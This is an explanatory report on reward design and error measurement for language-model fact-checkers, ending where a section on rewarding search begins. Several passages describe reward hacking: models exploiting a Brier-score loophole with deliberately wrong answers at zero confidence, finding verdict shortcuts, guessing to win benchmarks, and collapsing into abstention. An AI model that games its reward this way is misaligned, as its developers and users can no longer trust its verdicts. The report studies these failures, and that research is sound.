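# Reward design for language-model fact-checkers and the measurement of their error rates

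## What a language-model fact-checker does and how its mistakes are counted

A language-model fact-checker uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to return a verdict on whether a statement is true. Most designs also let the model consult a search engine or a collection of trusted documents. Much of the text these systems check comes from other language models, which write fluently but sometimes make factual errors, which researchers call hallucinations. The *checker* is the system that gives the verdicts, the *writer* is the model whose text it checks, and a *claim* is a single statement that can be true or false.

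Checkers sometimes accept false claims and object to true ones. Developers use checkers' verdicts to train models and to calculate published reliability figures, so these mistakes affect both the models and the figures.

### From a sentence to a verdict

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) uses a short passage about a surfer named Owen, who injures his head in 2015. According to its second sentence, he made a comeback in 2017 and has competed at the highest level ever since. A checker starts by splitting this sentence into two claims, that Owen made a comeback in 2017 and that he has competed at the highest level since then, because one could be right and the other wrong.

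Splitting involves several smaller jobs. For example, "he" has to become "Owen", or the claim can't be understood outside its paragraph. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instructs the model to pick out the part of the sentence that evidence could settle, rewrite it so that it stands alone, note how its parts relate, and then divide it. The model may also stop early and report that there is no verifiable claim. Statements without one are common in real material. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) pooled examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, and its first filter removed about 42% of them as ambiguous or unverifiable. One such statement was about whether "this" counts as overpopulation, without any indication of what "this" referred to.

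Splitting a passage into claims requires deciding how many facts to put in each claim. Lu and colleagues prepared the same material with different numbers of facts per claim, and one small checker in their tests was most confident with two facts per claim rather than one. They count the original passage as true only if every claim taken from it is true.

Next the checker needs evidence. Some checkers search a closed collection. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) compares each medical claim with the five closest-matching passages from four European cardiology guidelines. Others search the open web. *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to do this in a loop. The model writes a search query, reads the results, opens a page if one looks useful, and then decides whether to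 search again or give a verdict. It can make up to 30 calls to search or open a page, and makes about nine on average. The system hides pages published after the claim and blocks fact-checking sites so that the model can't copy a professional's verdict.

The model then compares the claim with the search results. A page about a different surfer called Owen might look relevant without showing whether the claim is true, and *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the model not to treat relevance as evidence of truth. Wang and colleagues use four verdicts, which cover most of the labels found in fact-checking datasets. The table illustrates them with invented search results for the claim about Owen's comeback.

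| Verdict | When the checker gives it | What the search might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence establishes the claim | Contest results from 2017 that show his return |
| Refuted | The evidence contradicts the claim | A reliable report that he returned in 2016 |
| Conflicting evidence | Credible evidence points both ways and nothing resolves it | Two equally good profiles, one with 2016 and one with 2017 |
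| Not enough information | The evidence is too thin for any other verdict | Pages about the injury, none about the return |

A checker that judges a sentence as a whole needs a rule for when the evidence supports some parts and refutes others. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* treats the entire claim as refuted if any part is, however well the evidence supports the rest.

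### Unsupported is not the same as false

A verdict of "not enough information" depends on what was searched as well as on the claim. Wang and colleagues state that it does not imply that the claim is false. They also drop all claims labelled "NoInfo" in SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, because the label means only that a particular set of research abstracts holds no evidence either way, and the open web might well hold some.

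The reported error rate can depend heavily on whether claims with insufficient evidence count as errors. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from them against Wikipedia where it had an article on the subject. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and was insufficient for the remaining 30.5%. The error rate is therefore 1.2% if only refuted claims count as errors, but nearly 32% if claims with insufficient evidence count too.

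Designers differ on whether to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it fails to support. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also applies the "refute" label to claims for which a thorough search finds no support. That seems defensible when the collection is so complete that it would contain evidence for any true claim, but much less so for claims about the career of a surfer whom few people have written about. Seo and colleagues use only two labels, attributable to the document or not, so contradicted claims and undocumented ones get the same label.

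*FActScore* (2023), a widely used measure, is the share of a text's individual facts that a named source supports, usually called *factual precision*. It measures support from that source rather than truth in general. In a typical application from *It's All Training* (2026), a model writes what it knows about Scipio Africanus. A second model breaks the answer into facts (he was a Roman general, he was a Roman statesman, he lived from 236 to 183 BCE) and checks each against his Wikipedia article, marking it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The score is the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, so an inconclusive fact lowers the score as much as a contradicted one.

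Counting a checker's mistakes requires reducing these labels to two. A checker *flags* a claim when its verdict is that the claim is wrong or unsupported, and otherwise *accepts* it. Which labels count as flags varies from system to system. For example, Masimov and colleagues' pipeline rewrites only refuted claims and accepts unverifiable ones. Two checkers' error rates are comparable only if both systems count the same labels as flags.

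### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Suppose a writer produces 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. A checker accepts 20% of the false claims and flags 4% of the true ones. Suppose also that researchers have a perfect *answer key*, a set of labels, usually from human reviewers, that they treat as the truth. Each claim then falls into one of four cells.

| | Checker flags | Checker accepts | Total |
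|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 caught errors | 10 missed errors | 50 |
| True claims | 38 false alarms | 912 rightly accepted | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of claims that are false before any checking, here 5%. The *miss rate* is the share of false claims that the checker accepts, 10 out of 50 or 20%, and *recall* is the share of false claims that it flags, 40 out of 50 or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that the checker flags, 38 out of 950 or 4%. *Precision of flags* is the share of flagged claims that are false, 40 out of 78 or 51%.

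So about half of this checker's flags are wrong, although it flags only one true claim in 25. This is due to the base rate. True claims outnumber false ones 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging 4% of the true claims produces about as many flags as catching 80% of the false ones. If the same checker read 1,000 claims of which 500 were false, it would catch 400 and raise 20 false alarms, and 95% of its flags would be right. With only 10 false claims in 1,000, it would catch 8 and raise about 40 false alarms, and precision would fall to 17%. The checker is the same in each case, so precision on one test set is a poor guide to precision on another with a different mix of true and false claims.

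In practice, many flags are wrong. Masimov and colleagues examined by hand all 606 flags that their cardiology checker raised on first drafts, and found that 284 identified real errors. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline and the checker was plainly wrong. In the other 87, the claim followed a different source or another version of the guideline. Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across four search setups. In *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, a purpose-built hallucination detector had a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers as failures. The researchers had a second model re-read every flag before they counted it.

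If someone publishes the checker's flags as the writer's error rate, the *reported error rate* is 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%, when the true rate is 5%. The 38 false alarms raise the reported rate and the 10 missed errors lower it, but the two effects need not cancel out. If 500 of the 1,000 claims were false, the same checker would give a reported rate of 42%, which is too low. Anyone who knows both of the checker's own error rates can use them to correct the reported rate.

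Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less useful. The checker gets 952 verdicts right (40 plus 912), or 95.2%, but a checker that accepts everything without reading it gets 95.0%. A better single number is Youden's index, *J*, which is one minus the miss rate minus the false-alarm rate. The working checker has a *J* of 0.76. The one that accepts everything has a *J* of 0, the same as a coin toss, because it misses every error and raises no false alarms. *J* gives the two rates equal weight, though one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other.

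When a fact-checker can give more than two verdicts, researchers often report precision and recall for each verdict separately, which can reveal behaviour that doesn't show up in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without search tools on AVeriTeC, a set of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. When the model answered "conflicting evidence", it was right 96% of the time (precision), but it gave that answer for under 3% of the claims with that label (recall).

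False alarms on individual claims accumulate over a passage. If a checker has a 4% chance of wrongly flagging each true claim, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 25% chance of flagging at least one claim in a passage of seven true claims. Under the rule that a single false claim makes the whole passage false, the checker would wrongly reject about a quarter of such passages.

### The same words for opposite mistakes

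Research papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on training with automatic rewards, a false positive is a missed error, in which the checker rewards a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term the same way. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a false positive is a false alarm, where the detector reports a hallucination but the human reviewers see none.

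Training papers use "positive" to mean "this answer is correct", while work on detection uses it to mean "there is an error here". Both usages are consistent, but the meanings of precision and recall change with them. Gupta and Joshi cite a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers, which means that nearly everything those checkers accept is right and that they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. Recall here does not measure the share of errors they catch. From here on, this report uses *missed error* and *false alarm* instead of "false positive" and "false negative", because each has only one meaning.

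The term "miss rate" can also mislead. Masimov and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.2%, but they divide the missed errors by the claims the checker accepted, not by all the errors it should have caught. Calculated the same way, the rate in the example above is 10 out of 922, or 1.1%, even though that checker misses a fifth of all errors. Their 3.2% projects to about 452 wrong claims among 14,274 accepted ones. The flags caught 284 errors, so the checker would have missed more than half of all errors, but this estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the 452 runs from 95 to 963.

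### What people use an error rate for

Developers can use a fact-checker's verdicts to train the checker itself. They compare the verdicts with an answer key and adjust the checker to disagree with the key less often. They can also use the verdicts to train a model that writes text. Seo and colleagues note that fact-checking models already serve as reward models, whose scores guide another model's training. The writing model gets a higher reward when the checker flags fewer of its claims.

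The third use is to tell the public how reliable a system is. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), one of the company's models listed the factual claims in each answer to two public sets of test questions, then looked them up on the web in batches of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. A similar grader checked answers to prompts representative of ChatGPT use. Human reviewers agreed with that grader on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to have correctly spotted more errors than the reviewers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, still reports a rate of this kind: the percentage of claims that a grading model with web access identifies as containing an error, on prompts chosen because the model being tested is likely to fail on them. This is therefore a reported error rate in the sense above, and OpenAI warns that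 it does not represent ordinary use.

The share of claims flagged as unsupported can depend heavily on the choice of checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI-written answers in Reddit's search, used two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%, and at least one flagged 31.1%. The audit concludes that the true rate cannot be recovered from these numbers alone.

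Both training uses usually rely on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

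Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Wang and colleagues have their model check each claim eight times, and the main part of the score is 1 if the verdict matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.375. On that part of the score alone, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If all eight get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that claim.

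A writer learns in the same way, except that the checker scores each answer. The formula uses only this score and doesn't account for whether the answer is true. Gupta and Joshi point out that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false answers, which score 1 and become more likely along with the true ones.

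## How the costs of misses, false alarms and abstentions set the checker's behaviour

Training moves a checker towards whichever verdict gets the most reward on average, so the points for each outcome determine which claims it should flag. For most reward schemes, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the policy with the highest average reward. Trained models don't always reach that policy, and recent experiments show some of the ways they fall short.

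### The cost threshold

Suppose that accepting a false claim costs the checker M points, flagging a true one costs A points, and right verdicts cost nothing. After reading the evidence, the checker puts the probability that the claim is false at p. Accepting the claim costs pM on average, because acceptance is a mistake only if the claim is false. Flagging it costs (1 − p)A. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pM, which rearranges to:

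flag when p > A ÷ (A + M)

With equal costs, the threshold is 50%, so the checker should flag any claim that is more likely false than true. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm (M = 9A), the threshold drops to 10%, and the checker should flag any claim with more than a 10% chance of being false, including many that are probably true. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank, which may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

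Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. Many reward schemes also give points for correct verdicts. In those schemes, M is the difference in reward between flagging a false claim and accepting it, and A is the difference between accepting a true claim and flagging it. For example, a scheme that gives +1 for a caught error, −1 for a missed error, −1 for a false alarm and 0 for correctly accepting a claim has a threshold of 33%, because M is 2 and A is 1, even though the scheme looks even-handed.

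### When accepting everything pays, and when flagging everything does

Rewarding accuracy is equivalent to setting M and A equal. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker catches 40 errors and raises 38 false alarms, so it gets only two more verdicts right than it would by accepting every claim. Its flags are right 51% of the time, just above the 50% needed for flagging to raise the expected reward.

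At a base rate of 3%, the same checker catches 24 errors and raises about 39 false alarms, so 38% of its flags are right. Its accuracy is 95.5%, against 97.0% for a checker that accepts everything. The two are equally accurate at a base rate of about 4.8%. Under an accuracy reward, if the checker can tell its strong flags from its weak ones, the best policy is to keep only those more than 50% likely to be right, so it flags less. If it can't, the best policy at 3% is to stop flagging altogether.

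The table gives the total cost of three policies on the 1,000 claims, at the original base rate of 5%.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Accept everything | Working checker | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50 | 48 | 950 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 450 | 128 | 950 |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 5,000 | 1,038 | 950 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 10 | 0 |

The last row describes a reward for catching errors with no penalty for false alarms. Flagging everything catches all 50 errors and incurs no penalty, although 950 of the flags are wrong. The working checker beats flagging everything once the penalty for a false alarm exceeds about 1.1% of the penalty for a miss, and it beats accepting everything until the false-alarm penalty is about 5% larger than the miss penalty. The usual accuracy reward penalises both mistakes equally, which puts it very close to the upper end of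 this range.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) produced both kinds of failure by training two small models to check short Python programs, half of which contained a bug. A model received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, whether or not it was. It received a reward for calling a program buggy only if it also gave an input on which the program failed. Flagging a buggy program should therefore be the better choice when the reward for giving such an input, times the model's chance of finding one, exceeds the fixed reward.

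When the ratio of these two quantities was 0.95, both models flagged at most 3% of the buggy programs after training. At a ratio of 2, they still caught bugs and recognised 79% and 78% of the correct programs, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they caught 93% and 87% of the bugs but recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs.

The cost threshold doesn't predict that last result, because flagging a correct program earned nothing while accepting it earned the fixed amount. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the result to spillover. A training step that makes the model more likely to flag a buggy program also makes it more likely to flag correct ones, and if the reward for catching bugs is large enough, this effect can outweigh what the model learns from the correct programs themselves. Too large a reward for caught errors can therefore cause false alarms even when a false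 alarm earns less than accepting a correct program. The exact ratios come from one run per model and probably won't carry over to other checkers.

The same experiments suggest that a checker may still be able to tell true from false after it has stopped flagging. In ten models that had collapsed on a logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's internal activations still ranked a random pair of problems, one of each kind, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time.

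### Training on data that is half false

Errors are rare in many real texts, so a developer may build training data in which half the items are wrong, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with programs. In the running example, 95% of the checker's flags are correct on such data, compared with 51% when 5% of claims are false.

The best threshold also changes with the base rate. Elkan derives how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate to another, and the rule is simplest in odds. The training data has one false claim for every true one, but in use there is one for every 19, so the odds that a claim is false must be divided by 19. A claim with a 50% chance of being false in training has a 5% chance in use. A checker that learned to flag claims at 50% on the balanced data therefore acts in use as though a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm. To weight the two errors equally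 in use, the developer can penalize a false alarm 19 times as heavily as a miss during training, or flag only claims that score above 95% on the training scale.

Both corrections assume that only the mix of true and false claims has changed, and that false claims in training resemble those in use. The resemblance is doubtful when developers create the errors on purpose. Bottman and Oblomkov's bugs, for instance, were single changes to working programs, and a writer's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

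Developers can also deliberately rebalance the training data. If a learner flags claims it rates at least 50% likely to be false, keeping only one in nine of the true claims lowers the effective threshold to 10%. Elkan recommends leaving the data unchanged and applying the threshold afterwards to the classifier's estimated probabilities. His argument concerned older methods such as decision trees, but the approach is attractive here because a developer can change the costs without retraining.

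### When the checker may abstain

Suppose a right verdict earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong verdict earns −k. A checker with confidence c in its verdict expects c − k(1 − c) points from giving it, which is positive when

c > k ÷ (1 + k)

A penalty of 1 for wrong answers gives a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, answering never scores worse than abstaining. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, points out that the common +1, 0, −1 reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are.

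Under that common reward, a checker with only two verdicts never gains by abstaining, because the likelier verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right. With k = 3, the checker should abstain when the probability of falsehood is between 25% and 75%. When the base rate of false claims is low, a checker can also earn points without reading the claims. If 5% are false, a checker that accepts every claim is right 95% of the time and earns points on average as long as k is below 19.

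Misses and false alarms can also have different costs. Suppose a miss costs 9, a false alarm costs 1 and sending the claim to a human reviewer costs 0.5. Accepting a claim has the lowest expected cost when the probability that it is false is below 5.6%, flagging it does when that probability is above 50%, and sending it to the reviewer does in between.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models in effect set k to zero. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, since even a wild guess might be right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, so developers who optimise for these tests will tend to produce models that guess.

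They propose stating the required confidence t in the instructions for each question, along with the penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t). A target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) They want the penalty stated because the right balance between answering and abstaining depends on it. One model could in principle be best at every setting if the penalty is stated, but if it is hidden, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right.

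So far, models respond poorly to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. This means that stating a penalty in the prompt is not enough. It doesn't refute the proposal, which is meant to change what developers optimise for.

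Putting the penalty into the training reward had a much larger effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty from 0 to 10 on competition mathematics problems, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, and abstentions rose from almost none to 34%. A penalty of 20 on logic puzzles produced a model that abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. It responded weakly, though in the right direction, and did not match the models trained for one penalty each.

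Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model abstain too often. The abstention rule is correct for a rational test-taker who decides question by question, but a model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once the model rarely answers, training gets almost no signal that could reverse the decline. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, weakens at the same rate as that signal.

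In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly always answered at first, but within ten training steps its median probability of answering fell to 0.8% or less on 500 questions set aside from training. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse in answering in all three paired runs. A larger model's probability of answering also collapsed, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

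Abstention collapse requires that answering everything loses points on average, and Che and colleagues built their training mix to meet this condition. A fact-checker could easily meet it too, since a checker that starts out right on 70% of a balanced set loses points on average once the penalty k exceeds about 2.3. Reports conflict on what happens with a penalty of 1. *KARL* (2026) describes abstention collapse under that reward, whereas Che and colleagues cite two projects, including TIAR, that reduced hallucinations without runaway refusal.

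GRPO adds another distortion, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one is wrong, the average score is −k/8 and the standard deviation is k√7/8. The wrong attempt then has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whatever the value of k. A single right attempt among seven abstentions gets about +2.65, so the effective penalty in groups like these is 1. A developer who set k to 9, intending a threshold of 90%, would be training towards 50% in these groups.

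### Paying for calibrated confidence

In another approach, the checker states a probability for every claim and the user makes the decision. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the checker its best expected score when it states the true probability.

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability q that a claim is false and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Lower scores are better. If the real probability of falsehood is p, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p. For a claim with a 30% chance of being false, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 0% gives 0.30. The unsquared gap is not proper. On the same claim it averages 0.42 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%, so it rewards the checker for rounding down.

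A checker trained this way can serve users who assign different costs to misses and false alarms. One user may flag claims at 50% and another at 10%, and the training gives the checker no incentive to adjust its probabilities for either. But a checker can be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies, without being useful. In the running example, a checker that gives every claim a 5% probability of being false is perfectly calibrated but can't identify any false claims. Its Brier score of 0.0475 looks excellent on its own but is worse than that of a checker that can tell true claims from false ones.

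When a model supplies an answer as well as a confidence, the Brier score alone creates a loophole, because a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this reward and accuracy fell to zero. Their own method adds a point for being right:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A model that has probability p of being right and states it honestly expects p − p(1 − p), or p², so a likelier answer always earns more. This guarantee does not extend to every proper rule. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalty, and in a toy guessing task it led the model to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. On real questions the logarithmic version did not collapse, though it was slightly less accurate.

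Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions could not be answered with certainty. *Calibration error* here is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, with answers grouped into ten bands by confidence.

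| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The added term lowered accuracy on the training task by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar datasets the error roughly halved to 0.21, which is still large enough that a checker would often put claims on the wrong side of a 10% threshold. The gain also varies by model. With Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

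It isn't settled whether training a model to state its confidence works better than rewarding abstention, because each method did better on the measure closest to its own reward. Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.31 for a model trained with an abstention reward, but they had to forbid it to abstain to measure this. Mohamadi and colleagues compared points earned under their own penalties, and a model trained to abstain earned more than a stated-confidence model whenever errors were penalised.

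Che and colleagues favour stated confidence because the model answers every question during training, so it cannot learn to stop answering. They recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer. The slope of p² is zero at p = 0, so a model that is never right has no incentive to improve. With double weight on correctness, their small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

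### Precision and F1 belong to a batch

Researchers usually report a checker's precision and recall, or their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × caught errors ÷ (flags + false claims)

F1 for the running example is 80 ÷ (78 + 50), or 0.625. The training described so far cannot use the reported metric directly as its reward, because it scores one claim at a time and a single claim has no useful precision or F1.

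If a developer uses F1 calculated on each claim separately as the reward, a false claim scores 1 if flagged and 0 if accepted. A true claim scores 0 if flagged, but accepting it gives 0 ÷ 0, so the software has to substitute a number. If it substitutes 0, false alarms carry no penalty and flagging everything is the best policy. If it substitutes 1, the reward is the same as accuracy. Precision is worse, because every accepted claim gives 0 ÷ 0. Substituting 0 again favours flagging everything, and substituting 1 means no policy can score higher than accepting everything.

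F1 does have a best policy over a whole batch, but the threshold for flagging a claim depends on the other claims. Flagging one more claim with probability p of being false adds 2p on average to the numerator of the fraction and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2p exceeds the current F1. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove more generally that the best threshold for a classifier with calibrated probabilities is half the best achievable F1, so it can never exceed 50%.

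For example, to maximise F1, a checker should flag an item with a probability of 10% if that is the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 0.67 and the threshold is about 33%, so the checker should not flag the same item. A fixed pair of costs for misses and false alarms could not produce both decisions.

The rule also makes a weak checker flag more. At a best F1 of 0.625, the threshold is 31%, as if a miss cost 2.2 times as much as a false alarm. At a best F1 of 0.2, it is 10%, which corresponds to M = 9A. Lipton and colleagues show that a classifier with no information maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. In the running example, that would score 0.095, while accepting everything would score 0, even though it would give such a classifier its highest accuracy.

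If a developer scores a whole batch of verdicts together, a correct flag receives the same reward as a false alarm in that batch. It is usually easier to score each claim individually with fixed penalties, and to measure precision and F1 on separate data with a realistic base rate. If precision on that data is too low, the developer can increase the penalty for false alarms, which raises the confidence the checker needs to flag a claim.

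## Rewards used to train fact-checkers: verdicts, evidence and search

A reward that scores only the verdict gives a lucky guess the same score as a verdict reached through careful research. On a test with equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecidable claims, guessing is right a third of the time, and training then reinforces whatever the checker did on those attempts, such as skipping searches. Developers therefore also reward the evidence a checker cites and the way it searches. The checker may also find ways to earn these extra rewards without doing the intended work, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

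### Rewarding the evidence along with the verdict

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to check claims against a fixed collection of documents. The model writes a plan, searches up to three times, and then gives a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information) and a list of the passages it relies on. The answer key contains the right verdict and the *gold evidence*, the passages that settle the claim according to the dataset's annotators. The reward is:

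reward = verdict points × validity weight + evidence overlap + format point

The right verdict earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 0. Evidence overlap is the number of passages that appear in both the model's list and the gold list, divided by the number that appear in either. It falls when the model omits a gold passage or cites an irrelevant one, so the model has no incentive to list every search result. A transcript that follows the required layout earns 1 format point.

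The validity weight reduces the verdict points for answers that cite too little evidence. If the correct verdict is "supported" or "refuted", the weight is 1 when the model cites all the gold passages, 0.5 when it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. If the correct verdict is "not enough information", the weight is always 1.

Suppose the gold evidence for Owen's comeback and later career consists of three passages, and the right verdict is "supported".

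| Answer | Verdict points × weight | Overlap | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, cites all three passages | 2 × 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Supported, cites two of them and an irrelevant one | 2 × 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Refuted, cites all three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supported, cites only one | 2 × 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The weight is meant to discourage a model from answering "supported" when it has confirmed the comeback but never checked the later career. That answer, shown in the last row, earns less than a wrong verdict with perfect evidence. The half weight applies only to claims with three or more gold passages, because the rule requires more than half and one out of two is exactly half.

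He and colleagues tested the models on five datasets. Their strictest measure, joint accuracy, requires the right verdict and exactly the right passages.

| Dataset | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after | GPT-4o, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 16.9% → 28.9% | 13.3% → 19.3% | 26.6% |
| EX-FEVER | 17.6% → 31.7% | 17.2% → 28.5% | 24.7% |
| FEVER | 19.0% → 49.1% | 13.1% → 40.1% | 41.1% |
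| SciFact | 22.8% → 38.8% | 14.4% → 31.7% | 38.3% |
| HOVER | 46.3% → 53.7% | 31.7% → 52.6% | 59.3% |

The training data came from the first two datasets, so the gains carried over to other kinds of claims. The trained Qwen model beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on four of the five datasets. When only the verdict counted, GPT-4o was ahead on every dataset except EX-FEVER. Much of what the Qwen model learned was to cite the right passages.

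He and colleagues removed each evidence term in turn and trained again, and the results suggest that both terms matter. Without the overlap term, the Qwen model's evidence score rose for about 40 training steps and then declined. Without the validity weight, the share of its answers that covered all the gold evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps, even with the overlap term in place. The researchers conclude that the model had found a shortcut to the right verdict. The curves fit that explanation but don't show what the shortcut was.

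### Is "not enough information" a cheap answer?

The exemption from the validity weight depends on the claim's true label, not on the model's answer. A model that skips the search and answers "not enough information" earns no verdict points if the claim is actually supported.

The evidence requirement can still push an unsure model toward "not enough information". Let s be the probability that the claim is supported, q the probability that the right verdict is "not enough information", and e the chance that the model's list covers all the gold passages if the claim is supported. Leaving out the half weight, answering "supported" earns 2se verdict points on average, and answering "not enough information" earns 2q. With s = 60%, q = 30% and e = 40%, the averages are 0.48 and 0.60, so the model does better with "not enough information" even though "supported" is twice as likely to be right.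 The effect should be strongest where gold evidence is hardest to find.

The table shows the share of claims with each label that the models judged correctly before and after training. (The per-label table in *Veri-R1* has some columns and rows swapped, as its averages reveal, and the figures here are in the corrected order.)

| Dataset | Qwen, supported | Qwen, not enough information | Llama, supported | Llama, not enough information |
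|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 78% → 79% | 40% → 45% | 68% → 85% | 36% → 32% |
| EX-FEVER | 51% → 53% | 42% → 67% | 48% → 60% | 43% → 52% |
| FEVER | 71% → 78% | 50% → 55% | 77% → 89% | 32% → 35% |
| SciFact | 49% → 46% | 64% → 90% | 78% → 60% | 42% → 74% |

On the first three datasets, both models got better at recognising supported claims, so the exemption did not make "not enough evidence" rewarding enough to displace the other verdicts. On SciFact, both models became much better at recognising claims without enough evidence and worse at recognising supported ones, most clearly the Llama model. The trained models also had the most trouble finding the gold evidence on SciFact, with average overlaps of 0.27 and 0.24, against 0.44 to 0.66 on the other datasets. The calculation predicts this pattern, but the results don't prove that the exemption caused it, because the researchers didn't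 train a version without the exemption. Their own explanation is that training made the models more cautious. Some extra caution was probably useful, since the larger untrained models in the comparison gave the "not enough evidence" verdict too rarely.

The exemption also affects the headline results, because joint accuracy doesn't require the right passages when the right verdict is "not enough information". On SciFact, the trained Qwen model's joint accuracy of 38.8% is the average of 11% on supported claims, 15% on refuted claims and 90% on claims without enough evidence.

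### Rewarding the search

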